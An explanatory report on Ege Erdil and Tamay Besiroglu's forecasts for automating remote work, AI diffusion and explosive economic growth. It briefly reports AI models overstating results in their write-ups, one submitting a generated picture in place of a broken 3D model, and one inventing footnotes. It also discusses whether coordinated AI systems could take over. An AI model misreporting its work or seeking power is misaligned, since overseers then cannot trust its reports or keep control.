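# Slow diffusion and economic integration in Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's AGI timelines

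## What Erdil and Besiroglu forecast, and how it differs from a capability milestone

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study artificial intelligence (AI) progress and its economic effects, expect AI to need until about 2040 or 2045 to do everything that people now do through a computer. They expect the world economy to grow about ten times faster than it does today once machines do most other work too. People who build AI tend to think the dates are too late, while most economists doubt that such growth is possible. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long wait partly because firms adopt AI slowly, but mainly because AI progress itself uses up computing power, data and capital that a growing economy has to supply.

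Erdil and Besiroglu met on a chat server for Metaculus, a forecasting website, they told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. Besiroglu was then a graduate student at Cambridge, and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. In 2022 Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, and he later hired Erdil. Fortune reported that Besiroglu launched a company called Mechanize in April 2025, and that Erdil and a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, joined him. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said that June, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). The company puts its market at about $60 trillion a year, the total of all wages worldwide.

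Both men have a financial stake in the event they forecast. That stake seems unlikely to explain their late dates, since a start-up that sells automation gains little by telling investors that full automation is twenty years away, and Erdil's dates were even later in 2023, before Mechanize existed. It is more relevant to their view of what AI lacks. They think AI's biggest gap is competent action over a long stretch of work, and Mechanize builds simulated workplaces to teach AI coding agents that ability. Investors valued the company at $500 million in April 2026, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a company tracker. Patel, whose interview supplies several of the forecasts below, disclosed that he is also an investor.

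### Four events and their dates

People use the word "timeline" for at least four events. A capability milestone is a demonstrated ability, such as a benchmark score or a solved problem, whatever its economic use. Full automation of remote work arrives when AI can do every task that people now do through a computer. Broad automation covers most of the economy, including physical work, so it needs robots as well as software. Explosive growth means world output rises by at least 30 percent a year.

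Erdil's main forecast is about when remote work will be fully automated. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he put his median at about 20 years, largely by extrapolating AI revenue, and gave around a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. He gave Patel the year 2045. When Besiroglu asked whether the question meant most remote work or all of it, Erdil answered "literally everything". Besiroglu took about five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's number for full automation.

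An AI that did nine-tenths of all remote work would drastically change offices, but it would not meet Erdil's strict definition of the event he forecasts.

Erdil gave his clearest growth forecast on an Epoch podcast in early 2025, where he and Barnett compared their views. He estimated that it would take about 35 years, within a range of 30 to 40, for US growth, or perhaps world growth, to exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. Barnett, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, expected the same threshold to be reached in 10 to 15 years.

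| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI that could do any job that can be done remotely | about 40 years (2063) |
| Erdil, early 2025, in Erdil and Barnett | the same | about 30 years (2055) |
| Erdil, early 2025, in Erdil and Barnett | US growth above 5 percent for a couple of years | about 35 years (2060) |
| Erdil, April 2025 | full automation of remote work | about 20 years (2045) |
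| Besiroglu, 2025, to Patel | the same | about 2040 |

The two podcast medians are about five years apart, which suggests that faster growth would follow remote automation by about that long. Erdil did not state such a lag, and the difference between two round medians is a weak guide to the time between the events. He was firmer about their order. In the April essay, he expected no substantial acceleration of economic trends until AI had already automated much of the economy. He gave no separate date for that broad automation or for explosive growth, which is a far higher bar than 5 percent growth.

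Erdil's dates have moved steadily closer. He told Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and, more importantly to him, about the revenue of the leading AI companies. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that growth of 30 percent was 200 years away. Barnett asked why someone who keeps revising in one direction does not make the full revision at once. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to see a bias, and that he did not believe the shortest timelines. Still, he gave medians of 30 and 20 years for nearly the same event within a few months, which suggests that either number is uncertain by about a decade.

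There is little record of how their forecasts have changed since then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts well-known researchers' forecasts up to April 2026, but for a looser event, the automation of most purely cognitive labour. Most of these researchers moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, and the commentary names Besiroglu as an exception. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 also moved to an earlier date, but the commentary mentions no revision in 2026 by either Besiroglu or Erdil. This report therefore uses their 2025 figures as their view, although AI has changed a great deal since they gave them.

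### Why they do not read job losses off test scores

When Patel asked how much it would mean if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026, Erdil said he expected it by the end of 2025 and did not think it would matter much. He argued that hardly anyone has a job that consists of booking flights, and that even travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so automating the booking would not replace most of their work. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that one might as well say everything a person does in the world is moving parts of the body, since the difficulty is in combining the simple pieces.

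Whether the remaining tasks take decades to automate depends on what they have in common. If most of them require the same missing ability, they could all be automated within a year or two of each other. If each needs its own training data and fixes, full automation remains far off even as individual tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu lean toward the second view because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Erdil uses the example of chess, where programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. To him, such a wide gap between people with similar brains suggests that evolution never optimized humans for chess, and machines can catch up quickly at skills that evolution neglected. Keeping a plan going when circumstances change doesn't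 impress people, because nearly everyone can do it, but it may be much harder to build into a machine.

Test scores mislead for the same reason. A person who does well in competitive programming is probably also a good engineer, but an AI can more easily have one skill without the other.

Besiroglu also told Patel that over about ten years, the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had gained perhaps three big abilities: playing difficult games, using language, and abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. By this rough count, AI gained one big ability every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in computing power. He said the abilities still missing might include coherence over very long tasks, autonomous action, and a human-like grasp of images and sound along with text.

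The forecast depends heavily on which of the two rates one uses. Measured by the calendar, three abilities take nine years and arrive around 2034. Measured by computing power, they take nine more orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu thought that only three or four were left before data centres, power supply and chip factories would absorb a sizeable share of world output. That is enough for one more ability. The rest would have to wait for a bigger economy or better algorithms, which makes a date in the 2040s start to seem reasonable.

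Three events in a decade are weak evidence of a trend, and counting code and mathematics separately would give a faster one. Patel objected more specifically that companies had turned existing language models into reasoning models with a small amount of extra training, and he asked why agency should be different. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because of everything that came before it. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of text that nobody had yet assembled. He allowed that agency might look just as simple in three or five years, which is a large concession from someone with a date near 2040, unless much else is missing too.

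Some evidence also counts against the idea of separate unlocks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed on over 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. But they chose text-based tasks that language models can already attempt, so the study leaves out the abilities Besiroglu considers missing.

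Erdil also does not treat today's failures as lasting limits. A month before the April essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reprinted a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which included none of the abilities that mattered by 2025. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil preferred to reason from the human brain. He used a thermodynamic bound to estimate that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, and he put the amount AI developers had used so far at up to perhaps 10³⁰. He spread the chance of success evenly over the fifteen orders of magnitude in between. Three more orders of magnitude by 2030 would then give a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by that year. He halved this to 10 percent because the model might be wrong, though he thought the true figure was higher.

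### How the judgements of 2025 have held up

Some of what the two men told Patel was soon out of date. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers dating from 1859. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a 2026 model, that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and helped to solve other long-standing problems.

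Erdil had offered the lack of creativity as a reason to think that automating research was further off than people supposed, and within nineteen months that reason had lost most of its force. His remark is arguably still literally true, since a proof is not a concept. The proof shows much less about jobs in general. Erdil had already told Barnett that economies employ very few mathematicians, and that science also depends on perhaps hundreds of other things that can delay it. Proving a theorem is also about as clean as a task can be. Unlike an office manager's work, it has a fixed goal and an answer that a computer can check.

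That reply is risky because anyone can say an ability was one of the easy ones after AI acquires it. Besiroglu did at least name a test in advance. He said he would update substantially if AI could download an arbitrary new game, with no tutorials in its training data, and play it to the end. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which is a similar test on a much smaller scale, made up of small unfamiliar puzzle games.

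In the April essay, Erdil also wrote that no benchmark captured AI's ability to automate remote work. Six months later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) made a serious attempt at one in *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

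The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an updated score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the result to July and gives it as 16.1 percent. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up, which now gives each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises its work until it improves. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so the July score probably understates what AI can do at the end of 2026.

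GPT-5.5's response to a request for an architectural rendering fits the argument about missing abilities. It submitted a picture from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was a malformed block. The Center for AI Safety also found that an automated judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score; checking the work takes the same computer skills as doing it. However, success rates did not fall on projects that had taken the human professional longer, so length itself may not be the obstacle Besiroglu thought it was.

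The index rose sixfold in nine months, and at that rate it would reach its maximum long before 2045. That would be weaker evidence against Erdil's forecast than it seems. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. The client has already worked out and written down what is needed, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

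Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get closer to a real job by handing over parts of his own. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, he describes giving AI agents three tasks, and they failed all of them:

- Rebuilding the web page for an economic model. The agent made a working site whose numbers were badly off. Ho gave even odds of success by about the end of 2027.
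- Writing an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and some forty comments, Ho would still have preferred to start again. He put even odds at late 2028 or early 2029.
- Moving a finished article onto two websites. One agent copied the main text onto the first site and then invented the footnotes. Even odds by mid-2028.

Ho still expected to have work in 2029. He wrote that if AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part would become asking follow-up questions during the recording. He expected to keep moving to whatever AI still did badly for "a handful more years". This is the travel agent argument applied to his own job, but the period he describes ends well before 2045.

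In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the exercise to more of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the points on a marking scheme. Ho's standard in February was whether he would use the result. An agent can earn two-thirds of the points on every task and still leave a person to finish each one.

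## Why they expect economic change to come through broad deployment

Even if an agent finished every one of those tasks without help, Erdil and Besiroglu would not expect the economy to grow much faster for that reason alone. They do not think the world is short of good reasoning. Patel raised the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. They agreed, and took it as an objection to the view that a data centre full of geniuses will transform the world.

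Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Physical power rose drastically, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, people moved into cities, and he thinks all this may have mattered just as much. A steam engine did little for a mill that could not borrow money, hire workers or get its cotton delivered. Economists call such inputs complementary because more of one brings little without more of the others.

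One weakness of the comparison is that a steam engine could not draw up a loan contract or plan a railway, whereas an AI that can do any job could work on all the complementary inputs at once. Erdil and Besiroglu would accept this, since it is how they expect growth to speed up. But to do that work, the AI would have to be in use in the banks and railways, which is what they mean by broad deployment.

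### What deployment supplies

Erdil gives the example of Edison's light bulb. Heating something until it glows is a simple idea, but Edison spent a great deal of time finding a filament that would last and give plenty of light for the heat it wasted. When he had a working bulb, around 1880, American homes had no electricity, so he also had to build power stations and run lines to the houses. A far cleverer inventor might have found the filament in fewer trials, but would still have needed to build as many power stations.

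Some inventions also depend on what people have already built. Besiroglu said that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel. Manufacturers found many of the improvements by making panels, a process economists call learning by doing. Erdil suggested that aircraft depended on better smelting in the late 19th century, which made metal easier to work with. Market size also matters, because enough people have to buy a new product to pay for the experiments behind it.

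AI developers also depend on the wider economy for data and money. People spent about thirty years filling the internet with the text that developers now use for training. Erdil asked Patel to imagine training a leading model on only 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), when Besiroglu put the usual amount in the tens of trillions. The internet has much less data on how people carry out long, messy work. Erdil thinks the cheapest way to get such data may be to deploy AI widely and learn from the results. OpenAI already does this on a small scale when it shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Customers' payments also help buy the chips for the next model.

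In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett estimate how much research and development (R&D) contributed to growth in US labour productivity, which averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from giving each worker more equipment. Private R&D added around 0.2 percentage points, and they credited public R&D with about the same amount, so R&D explains roughly a fifth of the total. Employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so most of the revenue from an AI that could do both would probably come from outside R&D.

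That one-fifth share may well be too low, because new equipment contains earlier inventions and this kind of accounting counts much of their value as part of the equipment's contribution. The share also comes from an economy where research effort grew slowly, so it would be a poor guide if AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold while little else changed.

### How quickly firms could take on AI workers

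Slow diffusion, the slow spread of a technology that already exists, is a limited part of their case. Erdil told Patel that present AI adds less to growth than one might expect partly because companies have to reorganise their work to benefit from it. He expects this to matter much less once AI becomes a drop-in worker, able to take over a whole job without that reorganisation. Companies already know how to hire people. A new employee in a particularly difficult job may need six months to become productive, and Erdil used that as a rough guide for AI workers too.

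The six months apply to a single hire, and to an AI that does not exist yet. Until it does, firms would be adopting AI the slow way. Since deployment supplies the data and money to build better AI, slow adoption also delays the AI that would be easier to adopt. Employing millions of AI workers would also require the chips to run them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think institutions will determine how fast the economy changes, however capable AI becomes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expected the economic and social effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". They compare AI with electricity and do not use "normal" to mean minor. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they argued that more capable models will not overcome the barriers to diffusion.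 Releasing a product is only one step in its diffusion. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

Narayanan challenged the idea of a drop-in worker in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, by comparing AI to the electrification of factories. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine that drove the machines through gears and belts. Simply replacing the engine with electric power did not work well. The gains came after owners brought power to wherever the work needed it, laid out the factory around an assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers. That took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent stage for AI will also take decades, and that it has not really started even in software engineering.

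Electricity is an imperfect comparison because an electric motor could not fill an existing job in a factory. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into an existing firm much more easily, so Erdil's six-month figure could be about right for that AI. Narayanan has better grounds for doubting that such an AI is close. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but if it might fail at any task, someone has to check all of its work.

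Some delays would remain even with perfectly reliable AI. Narayanan points to new medicines, whose clinical trials often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks exist but want to know how much of the economy these bottlenecks affect and how strongly they would hold back the rest.

### Regulation and uneven adoption

Erdil expects regulation to be the main obstacle to deployment, so he expects growth rates to differ mostly between jurisdictions, much as Britain and the Netherlands led the Industrial Revolution and other European countries had to catch up. Besiroglu suggested that a country like the United Arab Emirates might develop rules well suited to AI, which other countries would then copy. Patel asked whether the United States might embargo such a country instead. Besiroglu thought an embargo was plausible, but said that governments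 would also have a strong incentive to imitate the country.

Erdil thinks governments' success in holding back housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight is a misleading precedent for AI, because none of them would have doubled the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI regulation would resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because AI offers far more economic value than nuclear power stations and possibly an overwhelming military advantage. States do coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread anyway.

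They also looked at England's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology at home. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and England repealed it.

This precedent is weaker than it seems. England was trying to keep a technology from its rivals, whereas a government that regulates AI may want to limit its use at home, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. Large data centres are also harder to hide than blueprints, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged. But they expected training to become so cheap that enforcement would eventually require global surveillance, and cited estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to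 16 months. At those rates, the requirement would fall a thousandfold in about 7 to 13 years. Erdil later wrote, however, that most important algorithmic improvements seem to work only at large scale, in which case they would help a small, hidden developer much less.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. Two years later, Erdil still thought regulation was the strongest objection to expecting it. He told Patel that one could reasonably see a 10 to 20 percent chance of global coordination slowing AI enough to prevent such growth. People have held back from human cloning, but he thinks they are less likely to hold back from something as valuable as AI.

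### Whether AI research could run ahead of the economy

Many people in the field expect a much faster route, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors described in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In their view, progress can take off once AI learns the job of improving AI, even if it hasn't learned every other job. Better software would then reduce the computing power each AI needs, so the same chips could run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. People call this runaway process a software-only singularity because the stock of chips barely grows while it happens.

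The idea assumes that much of AI research is software engineering, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* states. AI is already good at software engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, judged that AI could already automate a major component of AI research. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026.

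AI researchers might also think much faster than people, and *AI 2027* supposes a factor of about 30. Besiroglu guessed that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become about a hundred times cheaper in two years, and Patel argued that savings like this would let AI researchers run many more experiments on the chips they already had.

Erdil first replies that research is hard to automate. METR's tasks have to be self-contained and easy to score, and he says real AI research is nothing like that. He and Barnett also went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14, but for only one of the five most important. This example gives his case little support, because medical scientists do physical work such as preparing tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their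 work on a computer. Besiroglu made a better point when he told Patel that AI was poor at judging which research directions would lead to something useful much later.

Erdil also expects AI's speed advantage to shrink as tasks become harder. He estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at more independent work, such as the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does.

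Even very fast researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Besiroglu pointed out that traditional software had improved by roughly 30 percent a year, about as fast as hardware. Progress in AI software sped up when developers began to use much more computing power, and many of the important new ideas came from the companies with the most chips. Patel objected that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil answered that a shortage of either good ideas or chips can hold up progress. He said a badly run laboratory will waste its chips, but a well-run one with too few chips is like an army with excellent leaders and only 100 soldiers.

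To find out how much chips matter, Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third of their normal progress. He chose one thirtieth because an AI that thinks 30 times faster on the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. It would do 30 times as much thinking, but each hour would be about a third as productive, so it would make progress about ten times faster overall. Taken at face value, the survey supports a very large speed-up without new chips.

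The survey was informal, though, and Erdil doubts that the answers apply to a whole industry, because a researcher who loses most of their chips can still borrow ideas that others discovered with theirs. Nobody has seen what would happen if everyone had 30 times less computing power. Besiroglu said that some companies do give different teams different amounts, but he knew of no published results. Researchers might also cope with a 30-fold cut but not a 1,000-fold one. Judging by how machines and labour combine in US manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett expect the process to stall before software becomes even ten times more efficient, though they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

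Erdil admits that his arguments are "not very strong", but his estimates imply that he is roughly 80 percent confident in them. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. If his arguments fail, he thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. Besiroglu told Patel that such a singularity would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived in 2027, since AI could only get there so soon through a great deal of software progress.

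### AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI could do much of the engineering in AI research but was still weak at producing results that researchers valued. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

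In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) described a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and because they had prior information about the method, their results are poor evidence of an ability to invent one.

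According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 30 percent chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions in February 2026, and Apolo reports that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65 percent of the expected pace. AI had also sped up AI research less than they expected. Still, at that pace, something expected to take two years would take about three, a small error compared with the gap between 2027 and Erdil's 2045.

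These results support Erdil's claim that research is hard to automate, but his claim about chips can't be tested until AI is good enough at research for chips to become the main limit. The results are also consistent with a large speed-up before AI can do the whole job, since a researcher who no longer has to write code has more time for everything else.

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. That prediction looks less secure. Research is not fully automated yet, but Clark describes AI doing a major part of it at a time when the best agents still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Repeating those ratings would show whether AI is quickly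 automating the remaining tasks.

### A separate AI economy

Patel suggested that AI could build its own factories, starting with a cluster of robot factories in the desert that build more robot factories, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Erdil finds this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because hardware would grow along with software. But chip-making relies on materials and equipment from all over the world, and recreating all that in one place would be extremely expensive. He accepts that a self-sustaining industrial base could be much smaller than the world economy, but he doubts that anyone would build one when using existing suppliers would be cheaper.

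As Patel explained it, Kokotajlo worries less about where the factories are than about when AI will have more physical power than people. On this view, AI could gain that power even while buying parts from ordinary suppliers. The Spanish relied on local labour to mine silver in the Americas, and the East India Company worked within India's existing economy, yet both took control. Erdil agreed that AI would eventually do most of the work in the economy and could probably take over if AI systems coordinated to do so. But he saw little evidence in present systems that AI would want to, and he thought it would have little to gain from breaking rules under which it already received most of the income.

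The cost argument is also weaker when governments are involved, because a country cut off from foreign suppliers might accept a much less efficient industry at home. Erdil told Patel that a few large countries could probably start growing very fast without relying on outside supply chains. They would start from a lower base and have to catch up somewhat first.

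## How gradual automation can still end in explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu base the argument of their 2023 paper on the fact that the world can spend its income on more machines but not on more working-age adults. If AI can do people's work, money spent on chips adds to the workforce, and a larger workforce produces more income to spend on chips. They argue that this loop could make growth ten times faster even if AI automates the economy one task at a time, because automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first.

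### Workers that investment can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output produces more of it, as with machines. Labour is not accumulable today, but it partly was in poor farming societies, where better harvests let more people survive. More people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved the harvest. Erdil and Besiroglu favour growth models that explain the long acceleration of the world economy this way. In these models, the acceleration stopped in the 20th century because population growth slowed in richer countries. AI workers would restart the feedback loop, because reinvested output could produce more of them.

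Suppose the AI workers also do research. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. The extra output pays for twice as much research, which eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, as implied by estimates from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling inputs therefore multiplies output by about 2.5, so the next doubling comes sooner. Scarce land or energy would weaken the effect, but growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling workers and machines by itself raised output by more than about 60 percent.

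Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Besiroglu illustrated this to Patel with the Nvidia H100, an AI chip that costs about $30,000 and, by some estimates, does very roughly as many operations per second as the human brain. If it ran software as efficient as the brain, it could earn an American worker's wage of some $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in about four to seven months. Besiroglu concluded that an economy with such AI workers might double in about a year.

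No such software exists, and the calculation leaves out electricity, buildings and robots. Wages would also fall as AI workers multiplied. The version in the 2023 paper includes energy and puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, an economy could grow by 30 percent a year if it invested a fifth of its income, a share that many countries already save. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest all of its income. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up the tenfold difference in less than a decade.

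### What a few human tasks cost

Both of these models assume that AI can replace workers everywhere. For an economy that still needs people for some tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model of bottlenecks. Output depends on many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI makes an unlimited amount of some of them. A fraction f of the tasks stays with people. A number called ρ (rho), which is below zero, measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. The further it is below zero, the stronger the bottleneck. Output then rises by a factor of

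f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

If a tenth of tasks stay unautomated and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold, the product of two tenfold gains. First, the workers and machines that AI frees move to the remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much effort. Second, the automated tasks become so plentiful that they partly make up for the scarce ones, which multiplies output by another ten. With a quarter of tasks left and ρ at −2, the gains are fourfold and twofold, so output rises only 8-fold.

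Much of the gain therefore depends on workers moving to tasks that have not been automated. If people could not retrain, the 100-fold gain would shrink to tenfold, and the 8-fold gain to twofold. If they can all move, output still rises tenfold in the first example even under the strongest possible bottleneck, where doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the 8-fold case pessimistic. They discuss it partly because customers may insist on a human teacher or therapist, and they think such preferences apply to 5 to 10 percent of tasks. But they concede they have little evidence about f, and that people might have to supervise unreliable AI in many more jobs. Assuming unlimited AI work is also optimistic, since they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

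### Why speed matters, and why the growth comes late

A large gain counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly. At 30 percent a year, output takes about 17.5 years to rise 100-fold and about 35 years to rise 10,000-fold. The 8-fold gain would have to happen within eight years to match that rate. A 100-fold rise over 40 years averages 12 percent a year, still faster than any large economy has grown for long.

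These averages hide changes over time, because each time AI takes over a task, the people it frees have fewer remaining tasks to move to. The table illustrates what the formula gives if ρ is −1 and AI automates 1 percent of today's tasks every year. It is not a forecast, and it again assumes unlimited input on the automated tasks.

| Year | Share of today's tasks left | Output compared with the start | Growth over the next year |
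|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 4× | 4% |
| 80 | 20% | 25× | 11% |
| 90 | 10% | 100× | 23% |
| 92 | 8% | 156× | 31% |

Fifty years into this process, AI does half of all the work and growth is still only 4 percent. An economist who extrapolated from those fifty years would badly underestimate growth over the next fifty. Slow growth in the early years is therefore weak evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's theory, but the theory would also be hard to test until most of the automation had happened.

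The result also depends on the assumption of unlimited input. If machines were instead 100 times as productive as people at each task they took over, full automation would raise output 100-fold, and growth in the same hundred-year process would peak at about 19 percent. If automation took 40 years, growth would still pass 30 percent near the end. So a delay can prevent explosive growth, but only if it is very long.

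Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that automation would take close to a century. They thought AI that can do everything would plausibly need at most about ten orders of magnitude more computing power than AI that visibly affects growth, and they expected better chips and algorithms to close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They therefore judged it "unlikely" (a 10 to 33 percent chance) that slow automation would block explosive growth. The objection that it would looks stronger if, as Besiroglu later estimated, the world can afford only three or four more orders of magnitude.

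Building things also takes time, so Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that actual investment moves only part of the way each year towards what savers want to invest. If growth would be 40 percent without delays, it falls to about 28 percent when investment takes a year to close half the gap, and to about 24 percent when it takes two. They consider this drop small compared with their uncertainty about everything else, which is fair, but either delay puts growth below their own threshold for "explosive". The nearest precedent they could find is China's best years, when growth was around 15 percent.

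Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections. They rated five, including regulation, as "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and four as "very unlikely", meaning a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the nine were independent, the chance that at least one would block explosive growth would be between 43 and 91 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect them to overlap, since an AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. Overall, they judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 percent, if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most or all of the work people do) arrives this century. By 2025 Besiroglu sounded more certain, telling Patel he thought such AI would bring explosive growth.

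### The case for weak links

Most economists expect much slower growth, mainly because of bottlenecks. When one industry becomes far more productive, its products get cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so overall growth comes to depend on the industries that improve slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A related idea, O-ring production, is that when a product needs every step done well, excellent work on most steps is worth little if one goes wrong. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

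Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in the late 2010s. In their model, growth might still be limited by the remaining tasks even if AI automated nearly everything, but it could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Charles Jones has since defended the cautious view. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a computer inverts a matrix in an instant but a person still has to choose the matrix. He argues that large gains won't come until AI has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

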